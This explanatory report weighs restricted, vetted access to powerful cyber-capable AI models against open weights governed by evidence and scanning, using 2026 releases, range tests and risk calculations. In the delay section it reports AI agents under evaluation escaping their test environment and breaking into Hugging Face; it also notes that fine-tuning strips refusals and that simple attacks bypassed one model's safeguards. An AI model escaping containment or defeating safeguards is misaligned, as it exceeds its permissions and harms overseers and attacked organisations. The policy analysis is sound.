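# Restricting access to powerful AI models, or governing them through evidence and scanning

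## What does it mean to restrict an AI model, and what is proposed instead?

Restricting access to an AI model means limiting the model, or some of its abilities, to selected users or to the company that built it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest American developers, began restricting their strongest systems for cybersecurity, because a model that finds flaws in software can help attackers as readily as defenders. A capable model might also help someone make a biological weapon. Critics of restriction would prefer to make strong models widely available and reduce the risks through published evidence of what a model can do, testing by outsiders, and automated checks on software, requests to models, and orders for synthetic DNA.

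A model of this kind is, physically, a very large file of numbers. Developers call the numbers parameters or weights, and set them by training the model on data. Anyone who holds the file and has enough computing power can run the model. With a closed model the file stays on servers that the developer or its cloud partners control. Users send requests over the internet and get answers back, so the developer can log what they do, filter it and cut them off. With an open-weight model anyone can download the file, run it and modify it. People often call such models "open source", although most come without the training data or training code, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). They also point out that openness runs in one direction: a developer can open a closed model whenever it likes, and can never close an open one. (The framework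 is joint work by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes the weights of its own models and so has a stake in the matter.)

Much of the argument concerns software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working method or program that uses one. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let anyone who connected to a machine crash it. The model also found several vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, and chained them into an exploit that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

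Finding a flaw takes the same work whether the finder means to repair it or to break in, which is what people mean by dual use. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". That request could come from a programmer preparing a repair or from a thief with a stolen copy of the code, and the wording would not show which. Most schemes for vetting users therefore look at who is asking, since identity may reveal the purpose when the request does not.

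### From internal use to open weights

A developer can keep a model in-house, post its weights on the internet, or choose one of several options in between, and can move the same model from one option to another over time. In practice, these options differ in how much the developer can still see, change or withdraw once other people are using the model.

| Release choice | What the developer still sees | What it can still change | What it can still withdraw |
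|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | All use, since only its own staff run the model | Everything | The whole model |
| Vetted access | Who each user is and, with logging on, what each one asks | The model, its filters and each user's permissions | One person's access, one ability, or the whole model |
| General access with safeguards | Requests and answers, from people it knows less about | The model and its filters | One account, one ability, or the whole model |
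| Delayed weights | As for a closed model until publication, then very little | As for a closed model until publication, then only later versions | As for a closed model until publication, then nothing |
| Open weights | Modified copies that users post in public | Later versions, which users may ignore | Nothing |

Vetted access requires many rules and checks. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as of October 2026, has three tiers. Individuals must show a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and can apply only for Defense Access, which covers work such as incident response and malware analysis. Red Team Access is for organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission to test them. It allows exploit development, is capped at 75 approved users, and requires proof of competence, such as security certifications or a recent credit for a reported flaw. Specialized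 Access, capped at 25 users, covers tests of power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government. Members without an exemption must let Anthropic keep records of their use, and the company may narrow or withdraw access if it sees a breach of its policies.

General access with safeguards opens the model to any customer and relies on measures such as trained refusals, filters and account bans to stop it from helping with harm. The developer has only a partial record of what customers do, because some businesses use closed models under "zero data retention", where the developer keeps no copy of the traffic. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warned that the company's more permissive cyber models might come with limits on zero data retention, particularly on other companies'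 platforms, where OpenAI may know little about the user or the purpose. In June, Anthropic began to require 30 days of retention for its strongest class of models.

A developer can, by contrast, withdraw a closed model completely and immediately. After a White House directive of 12 June 2026 barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, the company switched both off for every customer, Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

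A developer can also share a model's results without giving users access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes one such service, which began in August. Business customers have Claude Mythos 5 scan their own code and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs. They can't send the model requests, so they can't ask it for an exploit. The safeguard still depends on customers scanning only their own code, because a list of flaws in someone else's code could help an attacker even without an exploit.

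Z.AI delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3. Citing dual-use risks, the company first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access through a hosted service, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations, according to Tse and colleagues. Such a delay fails if the weights leak. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

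A developer that releases a model's weights openly gives up nearly all of this control. It can ask download sites to remove the file, but existing copies still work and people can share them, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Companies that host open models for others can still do some monitoring, since they know which models they are running, but nobody monitors copies on private machines.

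The only safeguard that comes with a downloaded model file is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning the model, or training it further, on a small number of harmful examples can undo this safeguard. Modifying the largest open models takes expensive hardware and real skill, so fewer people can do it, but a single competent team can remove the refusals and repost the modified model for everyone else.

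### GPT-2 and structured access

Developers were arguing about these choices well before models could break into computer systems. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but published only the smallest of its four versions because it feared the bigger ones would write more convincing fake news. It released a medium version in May, a large one in August and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, presents the gaps between stages as time to study risks and benefits, partly with outside partners.

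Other researchers spent the same months trying to rebuild the model. Several succeeded in whole or in part, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and one of them, Connor Leahy, announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI. When the last version came out, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and conceded that motivated people can replicate a language model without waiting for its release. That outcome is consistent both with the view that the delay was needless and with the view that it gave people time to prepare. The replications are more informative because they show how quickly outsiders can reproduce a withheld model when they understand how it was made and can afford the computing.

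The researcher Toby Shevlane thought GPT-2 also illustrated the wrong kind of control. His paper *Structured Access* (2022) starts from the fact that a model is both information that people can copy and inspect and a tool that they can use. Publishing the model file gives people both, but a developer who runs the model on its own servers can let people use it without letting them copy or inspect it.

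Structured access is Shevlane's term for controlled interaction with an AI model, and it has two parts. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. The developer can build them into the software, for example with a model that never learned a dangerous skill, or into the procedures around it, such as vetting, rules, rate limits and monitoring. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from getting round the use controls by retraining the model or building their own copy. Once a version of GPT-2 was released, it had no controls on modification or reproduction, so Shevlane classes its staged release as "selective disclosure".

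He thinks selective disclosure works for facts but not for know-how. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft. Its researchers worried about its offensive answers, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with the model unless they found a substitute for that code online, and then they could do everything with it. Releasing only part of the information could not have limited people to harmless uses. OpenAI's handling of GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, came closer to what he wanted. Approved users reached the model through an online service, and OpenAI sorted uses into those it generally allowed, those it forbade, such as spam, and those it judged case by case.

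Shevlane raises the objection that structured access gives a great deal of power to developers who also have something to sell. He replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules that developers apply, perhaps through a shared repository in which a neutral body decides how to make each model available. He also argues that publishing the weights would not transfer the developers' lost power to the public, because each person could use the model as they like but would have no say in how others use it.

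The second strand seems right within its limits, but the first depends on institutions that have been slow to appear. When the restricted releases of 2026 began, the companies wrote the criteria for access, and organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for admission, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic itself suggested that an independent third party might eventually be better placed to do the work.

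### Marginal risk

Whether a restriction is worth its cost depends on how much harm a release would add. Marginal risk, the term that Kapoor and colleagues put at the centre of their analysis, is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools, closed models among them:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Some invented figures show how marginal risk works. Suppose criminals using today's tools break into 100 companies a year, and would break into 130 with a new open-weight model. The marginal risk of the release is 30 break-ins a year. Now suppose criminals can already trick a closed model into helping them, so 120 break-ins would happen anyway. Releasing the open model then adds only 10. Finally, suppose defenders who never had access to the closed model use the open one to repair their systems, preventing 8 of the 130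 break-ins. The total is then 122, so the release adds 2. The model is the same in all three cases, but its marginal risk depends on assumptions about the baseline and about who else uses the model, so two careful people can disagree about the same release.

To force such assumptions into the open, Kapoor and colleagues ask any study of misuse to go through six steps:

- name the threat and the attacker
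- describe the risk that exists without open models
- describe the existing defences
- give evidence of the added risk
- judge how easily new defences could meet it
- state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions

They tried this on seven earlier studies and found six incomplete. Of the seven, the cybersecurity study was *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). They added that an incomplete study could still be correct, but it could not by itself show that open models had increased the danger.

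In February 2024, they concluded that open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the work with open models, and they stated their assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. Models now find thousands of serious vulnerabilities, so the conclusion is out of date, though the method used to reach it has held up better.

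The method also has limits, some of which its inventors list. It gives no way to weigh added risk against added benefit, and it cannot account for dangers that nobody has thought of. Tse and colleagues also warn that small increases in harm compound across successive releases. If each of ten releases increases harm by 5%, each increase looks tolerable, but the total harm ends up about 63% higher.

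### The restricted releases of 2026

OpenAI moved first, with a modest pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber that began on 5 February 2026. People who verified their identity would meet fewer refusals when they used OpenAI's models for security work. OpenAI also offered defenders $10 million in usage credits, and observed that many capable models, including open-weight ones, would soon be broadly available anyway.

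Anthropic took a more drastic step two months later, on 7 April, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to the members of Project Glasswing, who included three cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), four hardware makers (Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA), the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, the non-profit Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Members were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, and to share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which members would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. The company also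 gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and committed to reporting publicly within 90 days.

Anthropic said it restricted the model because it expected comparable abilities to spread before long, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely, and wanted defenders to have the capability before attackers got something similar. It also called the new abilities another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI. Anthropic hoped to release the model more widely eventually, but only once better safeguards were in place. The independent developer Simon Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

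OpenAI responded within a week. On 14 April it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse security work less often and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. It also said it would extend Trusted Access for Cyber to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) interpreted this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards checking who uses them. OpenAI presented its approach as a matter of principle, saying it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and wanted objective criteria, such as identity checks, that it could automate over time.

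In practice, the two companies' approaches were more similar than that sentence implies. GPT-5.4-Cyber went only to the highest tiers of the programme, and OpenAI began with a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. According to a later OpenAI post, the company also gave the model to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute so that these government testers could examine its abilities and safeguards. OpenAI released a successor in limited preview on 7 May, alongside *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). The main difference was that Anthropic picked organisations whose failure would hurt the most people, while OpenAI set conditions and invited anyone who met them to apply.

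On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months. It also conceded that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools, far more than a hand-picked programme could reach. But general release required safeguards that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

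Seven days later, on 9 June, Anthropic made the general release, putting out a single model as two products. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, was for the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Requests to Fable 5 pass through a classifier, a smaller automated system that flags dangerous ones. When it flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions. Both products were less than half as expensive as Mythos Preview, at $10 for every million tokens a customer sent and $50 for every million the model produced. Anthropic also planned a separate programme to give selected biology researchers access to the model with the biology filters off and the cyber filters still on.

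Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company had gone from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version in less than three months. The statements of 2 and 9 June make the change look even more abrupt. They are probably consistent, because Anthropic accepted less precise safeguards in order to make the general release. In early June it had described the challenge as building safeguards that were both strong and precise. The ones it released were strong but, by its own account, too broad. They would sometimes catch harmless requests, and for the time being they diverted most questions about biology and chemistry.

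The split also changed what Anthropic restricted. In April it had withheld a whole model, including its uses outside security. From June it withheld particular abilities, so two customers using the same weights could get quite different help depending on which filters applied to them. In October it opened applications for the three tiers of its verification programme and moved the Glasswing members into the strictest tier.

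### Wide access, published evidence and scanning

The rival proposal gives much less weight to who the user is. It holds that strong models should be widely available, preferably as open weights, and that safety should come from knowing what the models can do and strengthening the defenses an attacker would have to get past.

Openness most directly helps outside testing. Tse and colleagues argue that independent researchers who have a model's weights can compare the developer's claims with the model's behaviour, study its internal workings, and attack it with the tools a criminal would use. Defenders can adapt the model and run it on their own machines, which keeps sensitive code away from any outside company. In exchange, the evidence has to meet a higher standard. A capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do, normally examines the product as the developer ships it. For an open-weight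 model, Tse and colleagues want the developer to fine-tune it for harm before release and measure the worst that an attacker could get out of it. The effort would depend on how the model compares with the best closed models. A release that surpasses them would get outside audits and the most intensive evaluation, while one well behind them would need only light measures.

The same framework also recommends restricting some models, through staged release or access for vetted researchers when risks fall in a middle band, and by suspending release when risks are unacceptable. So the two camps share more tools than their slogans suggest. They disagree about whether, by default, a developer must show that a strong model is safe before releasing it or show that it is dangerous before withholding it.

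Scanning, or automated checking for danger, is the remaining part of the proposal. The word covers three operations that have little in common.

Scanning code means searching software for vulnerabilities so that its owners can repair them. OpenAI says its Codex Security, which does this, had helped repair more than 3,000 critical and high-severity vulnerabilities by April 2026. Code scanning complements open weights because no attacker can exploit a repaired flaw, whichever model they have. But finding a flaw doesn't protect the software until the flaw is repaired, and by June Anthropic was describing verifying, disclosing and patching flaws as the bottleneck.

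Scanning requests means reading what people ask a model and blocking or recording the dangerous part, as the classifiers on Fable 5 do. It allows a developer to offer a strong model to the general public. But it only works if someone other than the user runs the model, so a person with a downloaded copy can avoid it completely. Anyone who wants both open weights and scanning has to explain who would do the scanning. Companies that host open models could do some of it. Dual use also makes scanning difficult, because searching for vulnerabilities is not in itself misuse. Kapoor and colleagues doubted that even the developers of closed models could reliably identify the harmful cases.

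Some laboratories manufacture DNA to order and scan the sequences customers request to avoid supplying material for a biological weapon. Tse and colleagues count mandatory scanning among the measures that allow a society to tolerate more capable open models, since a plan for a pathogen does no harm until somebody obtains the material. Scanning works the same way whether the customer consulted a closed model, an open one or a textbook. But it covers only the laboratories that carry it out, and machines that make DNA have been spreading to more places. For this reason, Shevlane cited calls in 2022 for manufacturers to build locks into the machines.

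## Why do some want dangerous capabilities held back?

Supporters of restricted access start from the claim that the strongest models can now take over a defended computer network with no human help. They also argue that nobody can take back published weights, that defenders need a head start because they work more slowly than attackers, and that a small chance of a very large loss can justify waiting. These arguments support different kinds of restriction, and a person can accept one argument and reject another.

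### What the strongest models can do

The best public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack on its own. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended range in which the testers had planted a way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had completed a harder range with no planted way in.

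Zero Energy imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, helped review the design. The network has three separate groups of Windows systems, for corporate work, management and research (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). Its protections include signed or encrypted internal traffic, software that watches each machine for attacks, and a dedicated workstation for the most powerful administrator accounts. Each model started on a machine connected to the network, but had no login credentials for the network. The testers gave it no guidance beyond its goal, which was to recover the hash (a scrambled form) of the research administrator's password and so gain control of the research group's Windows systems.

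According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on AISI's cyber range. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while an infrastructure fault cut short the twelfth, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the title of Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

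Both Astra models formed and tested hypotheses about how the hardened services worked, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior on its ranges before.

Several features of the test made the attack easier than a real one. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Automated defences were running, but no security team was watching, so the test can't show whether the models would have escaped notice. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it didn't work well on the simulated machines. The most serious problem was a misconfigured router, which let the models disguise their traffic as internal and reach protected servers without first breaking into the outer machines. The result is therefore much better evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one, and AISI plans to test the two separately.

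Other features of the test could make the result an underestimate. The models might have performed better with a larger budget, better tools or a human guide. AISI also tested them on only one small network, which had no cloud services or real users and so had fewer ways in than most companies' networks.

Because the test ran without safeguards, it is a poor guide to what a member of the public can do with OpenAI's service, where filters are on and the company vets people who want fewer of them. It comes closest to showing what an attacker would gain if somebody published the weights of a model this strong, since anyone with the skill could then train the refusals away.

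Other results are similar. The security firm Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges using real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. OpenAI puts both Astra models in its highest class for cyber risk, "Critical". One way for a model to qualify is to devise and carry out a new attack from start to finish against a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. AISI thinks its own results support the rating.

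### Nobody can recall published weights

A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, but can publish withheld weights later. Being able to wait is more valuable when the developer knows less about the model, because the model may turn out to be more dangerous than the tests suggested.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past the safeguards on Z.AI's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. A company running a closed model could respond to such a finding by changing its filters. Z.AI could improve the next version but could not repair the copies people had already downloaded. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.AI. They also acknowledge that the model's abilities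 can help defenders.

Supporters of open weights sometimes answer that many users will improve a public model, as volunteers have improved open-source software for decades. David Wroe, a fellow at the Australian research institute ASPI, replies in Open Forum's *Balance of terror* that this confuses accidental bugs with deliberate misuse. Fixing the public model does not stop a criminal from using a modified private copy.

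The argument is sound, but it applies only to weights. Claude Mythos Preview was a closed model, so Anthropic could have offered it to everyone and withdrawn it later. Withdrawal would not have undone what customers did in the meantime, since an exploit keeps working after its owner loses access to the model that wrote it. Released weights are permanent, but they become less useful to attackers as software owners repair the flaws that the model can find.

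Irreversibility also limits what a regulator can do. In June, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the authorities should block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests. Reversal can work for a closed model, but for open weights only blocking the release in advance would help much.

### Defenders need more time than attackers

An attacker needs one flaw and one working exploit, and can use them the same day. The owner of the software has to confirm the flaw, write a fix, check that it doesn't break anything else, and install it on every affected machine. If both sides receive a powerful model at the same time, the attacker benefits first. Supporters of restriction conclude that defenders should receive it earlier.

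Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, thinks speed is not the only difference between attackers and defenders. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), Martin reports Chismon's point that attackers get a clear signal of success, because an exploit either works or fails. Automated systems do well with such signals. Defensive work often has no clear end point, and it takes place on live systems, where a bad repair can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. A human therefore has to weigh each step and take responsibility for it. Even if both sides had the same model, defenders could not use it as freely as attackers.

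Old equipment makes defense harder. *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (Ellis, 2026) describes an airport machine that still runs Windows XP because nobody has updated one of its programs, which depends on even older software. Meanwhile, an attacker can automate exploits for publicly known flaws and try them on tens of thousands of targets.

Both leading American companies rely heavily on this argument. Anthropic says the members of Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before malicious users had comparable models. Daybreak is OpenAI's programme of restricted access for security work. The company's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) promised to give trusted defenders strong models before attackers could use such tools at scale.

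A head start helps only as far as defenders use it to make repairs. It helps most with software whose makers can release updates quickly. It does very little for Ellis's airport machine, which will be just as exposed in six months if nobody can update it. The argument is therefore strongest for a short delay with a definite repair programme, and much weaker for just keeping a model out of circulation.

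The attacks recorded so far don't show how well giving defenders a head start has worked. By late September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports that in November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned that attackers could now exploit long-tolerated flaws at a new scale, though officials still had not seen a matching rise in exploitation. The head start may have worked, or attackers may have adopted the tools more slowly than people feared. The length of any head start also depends on how soon other developers catch up.

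### When a delay is worth its cost

Suppose a release could cause a severe harm but probably won't. Withholding a harmless model by mistake costs some months of its use. Releasing a dangerous one by mistake could cost far more. Because the two mistakes differ so much in size, waiting can be the better bet even when the harm is unlikely. Delay pays when

f × p × L > C

Here p is the probability that the release leads to the severe harm, L is the size of that harm, f is the share of it that delay would prevent, and C is the cost of the delay. The left side is the harm that delay prevents on average. Both p and L should cover only the release's marginal risk.

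The following example uses illustrative figures, with a harm of $100 billion and a delay cost of $1 billion. Each cell gives the average harm prevented and the better choice.

| Probability of the harm (p) | Delay prevents 5% of it (f = 0.05) | Delay prevents 20% (f = 0.2) | Delay prevents 60% (f = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $25 million: release | $100 million: release | $300 million: release |
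| 2% | $100 million: release | $400 million: release | $1.2 billion: delay |
| 10% | $500 million: release | $2 billion: delay | $6 billion: delay |

If delay would prevent 60% of the harm, it is worthwhile once the probability of harm exceeds about 1.7%. That threshold rises to 5% if delay would prevent 20% of the harm, and to 20% if it would prevent only 5%. So a low probability can justify delay, but only if the delay would prevent much of the harm.

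People who disagree about a release often argue about p, the probability of harm, when they really disagree about f, the share of the danger that a delay would remove. Suppose defenders could remove 60% of the danger in six months, but somebody else publishes an equally strong model after two months, when defenders have removed only 20%. That lowers f from 0.6 to 0.2. If p is 2%, the better choice changes from delay to release, even though the model is as dangerous as before.

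The size of the harm is also uncertain. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked machines, and puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. He was arguing for slower development rather than limits on users, and his figure is a worry about the future rather than a measurement, but it indicates the scale of loss that people on this side have in mind. The formula is also easy to abuse, because a large enough L justifies delay at almost any probability, and the same reasoning would stop nearly every new technology. Anyone who proposes a delay should therefore give some evidence for p, even though waiting for proof of harm is also dangerous.

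Delay can reduce security as well as revenue. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests. Willison quotes the company's explanation that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Hugging Face completed the analysis on its own servers with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI. Vetting responders before the emergency might have avoided the problem.

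Costs also accumulate during a delay, while each extension usually prevents less harm than the last, so the formula should apply to each extension as well as to the whole delay. Suppose a $100 billion harm has a 10% probability, and every three months of delay cost $800 million. If the first three months prevent 15% of the harm, they save $1.5 billion on average and are worth it. If the next three prevent another 5%, they save only $500 million, which is less than they cost. The six-month delay would still pass if judged as a whole, because it saves $2 billion and costs $1.6 billion. A developer that announces a delay should therefore say when it will reconsider.

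The calculation also favours narrow restrictions. Filtering requests for exploits barely affects most customers, while withholding a whole model deprives them of everything else it can do. If both prevent a similar share of the harm, the filter is better. In June, Anthropic moved from withholding a model to withholding particular abilities, which fits this reasoning.

### How firmly the companies hold this view

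Anthropic was less confident early on than its dramatic April announcement suggested. About a month later, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that evaluates Claude for risks, told The New York Times that the company did not "truly know what is the best way to roll out models like this". In the article, which The Star reprinted as *Is Anthropic's new AI really that scary?* (2026), outside security experts disagreed about whether Anthropic had made the right choice.

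Anthropic came to support stricter regulation over the following months. In his June essay, Amodei called for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models, with a government power to block those that pose unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research. He acknowledged that laws written too early can impose pointless work and miss the real danger, which he said was why Anthropic had until then supported only transparency rules. He now thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules.

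OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in *The Defender’s Window* that other companies had published open-weight models with cyber capabilities only a few months behind the best. Before the next one's weights were released, he forecast that it seemed "likely to significantly accelerate the threat landscape". They were due at the end of August. He published this on 17 August with a link to the launch page of GLM-5.3, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes. His immediate conclusion was that defenders must find and fix their flaws before attackers do. OpenAI had also objected in April to deciding centrally who gets to defend themselves, so its view is closer to support for broad vetting than for keeping models secret.

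### Have earlier alarms come to nothing?

Nathan Lambert objected in April that people had heard such warnings before. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he recalled the fears about open models when OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 and again when it released GPT-4 in 2023, and said both waves "came and went". He also thought that few attackers could afford to run a model like Mythos. He roughly estimated that a model with 8 trillion parameters would need about 100 high-end chips, at around $10,000 a day.

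The history is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of disaster, but it covers few cases, and their outcomes were mixed. Lambert himself observed that open image generators had already enabled fake sexual images of people without their consent, so at least one earlier fear came true. He also considered the cyber risk far more tangible than the mostly hypothetical dangers people attributed to GPT-4. The warnings of 2026 rest partly on working exploits and on tests in which models took over networks, whereas those about GPT-2 rested on guesses about how people might use convincing text.

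Evidence about open models changed quickly after Lambert wrote. In July, the American and British government institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on 41 tasks that involved attacking hardened software. It never managed to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models with safeguards off did so in 20 tasks on average, which supported Lambert's view. GLM-5.3 followed, and in Z.AI's own tests it scored 54.4% on the same benchmark, against 24.4% for its predecessor and 78.0% for Claude Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, less than a tenth of Lambert's estimate, so hardware is a weaker barrier than he supposed, at least for a model somewhat less capable than Mythos.

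Lambert (2026) returned to the question on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, after a run of critical vulnerability disclosures that some people called "Black October". He described the disclosures as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. He also thought the strain on emergency responders looked like the system working, since more people were trying to repair the internet. A surge of disclosures is an ambiguous sign, because defenders who find more flaws also disclose more of them. His objection is still a reason not to treat every new model as a catastrophe, but it is no longer much reason to expect this alarm to fade like the one over GPT-2.

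### Are the companies protecting their business?

Restriction can also serve commercial ends. A company short of computing power has a reason to limit how many customers use an expensive model, and citing caution looks better than admitting to a shortage of chips. Mythos Preview cost users five times as much as Anthropic's Opus model. Lambert guessed that it was about twice as large and much less efficient to run, but did not accuse Anthropic of using caution to hide a chip shortage.

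Later events are some evidence against the charge, but not enough to dismiss it. In June Anthropic offered everyone a model of the same class as Mythos Preview at less than half the price. Better safeguards could explain that release, and cheaper ways to serve the model could explain it equally well. But a shortage of chips doesn't explain why Anthropic then kept filters on cybersecurity and biology for paying customers, or why it vets people before lifting those filters. Higher prices and usage limits would have saved computing power more easily.

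Fear of imitation is a more plausible commercial motive. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model, so each new customer of a closed model might be a competitor collecting answers. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director, said Moonshot had used outputs from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Most AI companies forbid distillation in their terms, but its legal status is unclear. Restricting a model to selected organisations makes distillation harder. This commercial motive overlaps with the security motive. If distillation can transfer the ability to write exploits, preventing it also lengthens the defenders' head start. Anthropic's general release of Fable 5 suggests that fear of imitation did not outweigh the value of new customers.

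Both sides have money at stake. Jensen Huang, who wants more open American models, runs Nvidia, which sells the chips they run on, while Anthropic competes with the free models it warns about. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused his company of hype and of trying to shape regulation in its own favour. A commercial motive doesn't make a warning false, but the company's word should count for less than a test by somebody without a stake. Such a test was hard to obtain in April. Pavel Gurvich, who runs the security company Tenzai, complained that Anthropic had made very bold claims that outsiders could not assess, and independent researchers soon showed that existing systems could find the same flaws. The December test is more persuasive in this respect, because a government institute designed the network, ran the models and published the errors in its own setup.

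## Why do others want strong models widely available?

Most people who want strong models widely available accept that the models can help attackers. They think that defenders would gain more, that anyone who wants a restriction should have to show it is needed, and that a few companies and officials should not decide who may use the best AI.

Joshua Saxe made the fullest case about defenders in June 2026, after a White House directive led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Saxe founded the Meta team that tested how well the company's models could hack, and has since co-founded a security company, so he has both experience and a business interest in the subject.

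### Defenders were already losing

Saxe's *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* starts from how poor security was before modern AI. Companies often pay testers to attack their networks, and in his experience the testers succeeded "to an alarming degree". Few people dispute this. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, also describes attackers as having had significant structural advantages. If attackers can usually get in already, a new tool for getting in adds less harm than it would if networks were well defended.

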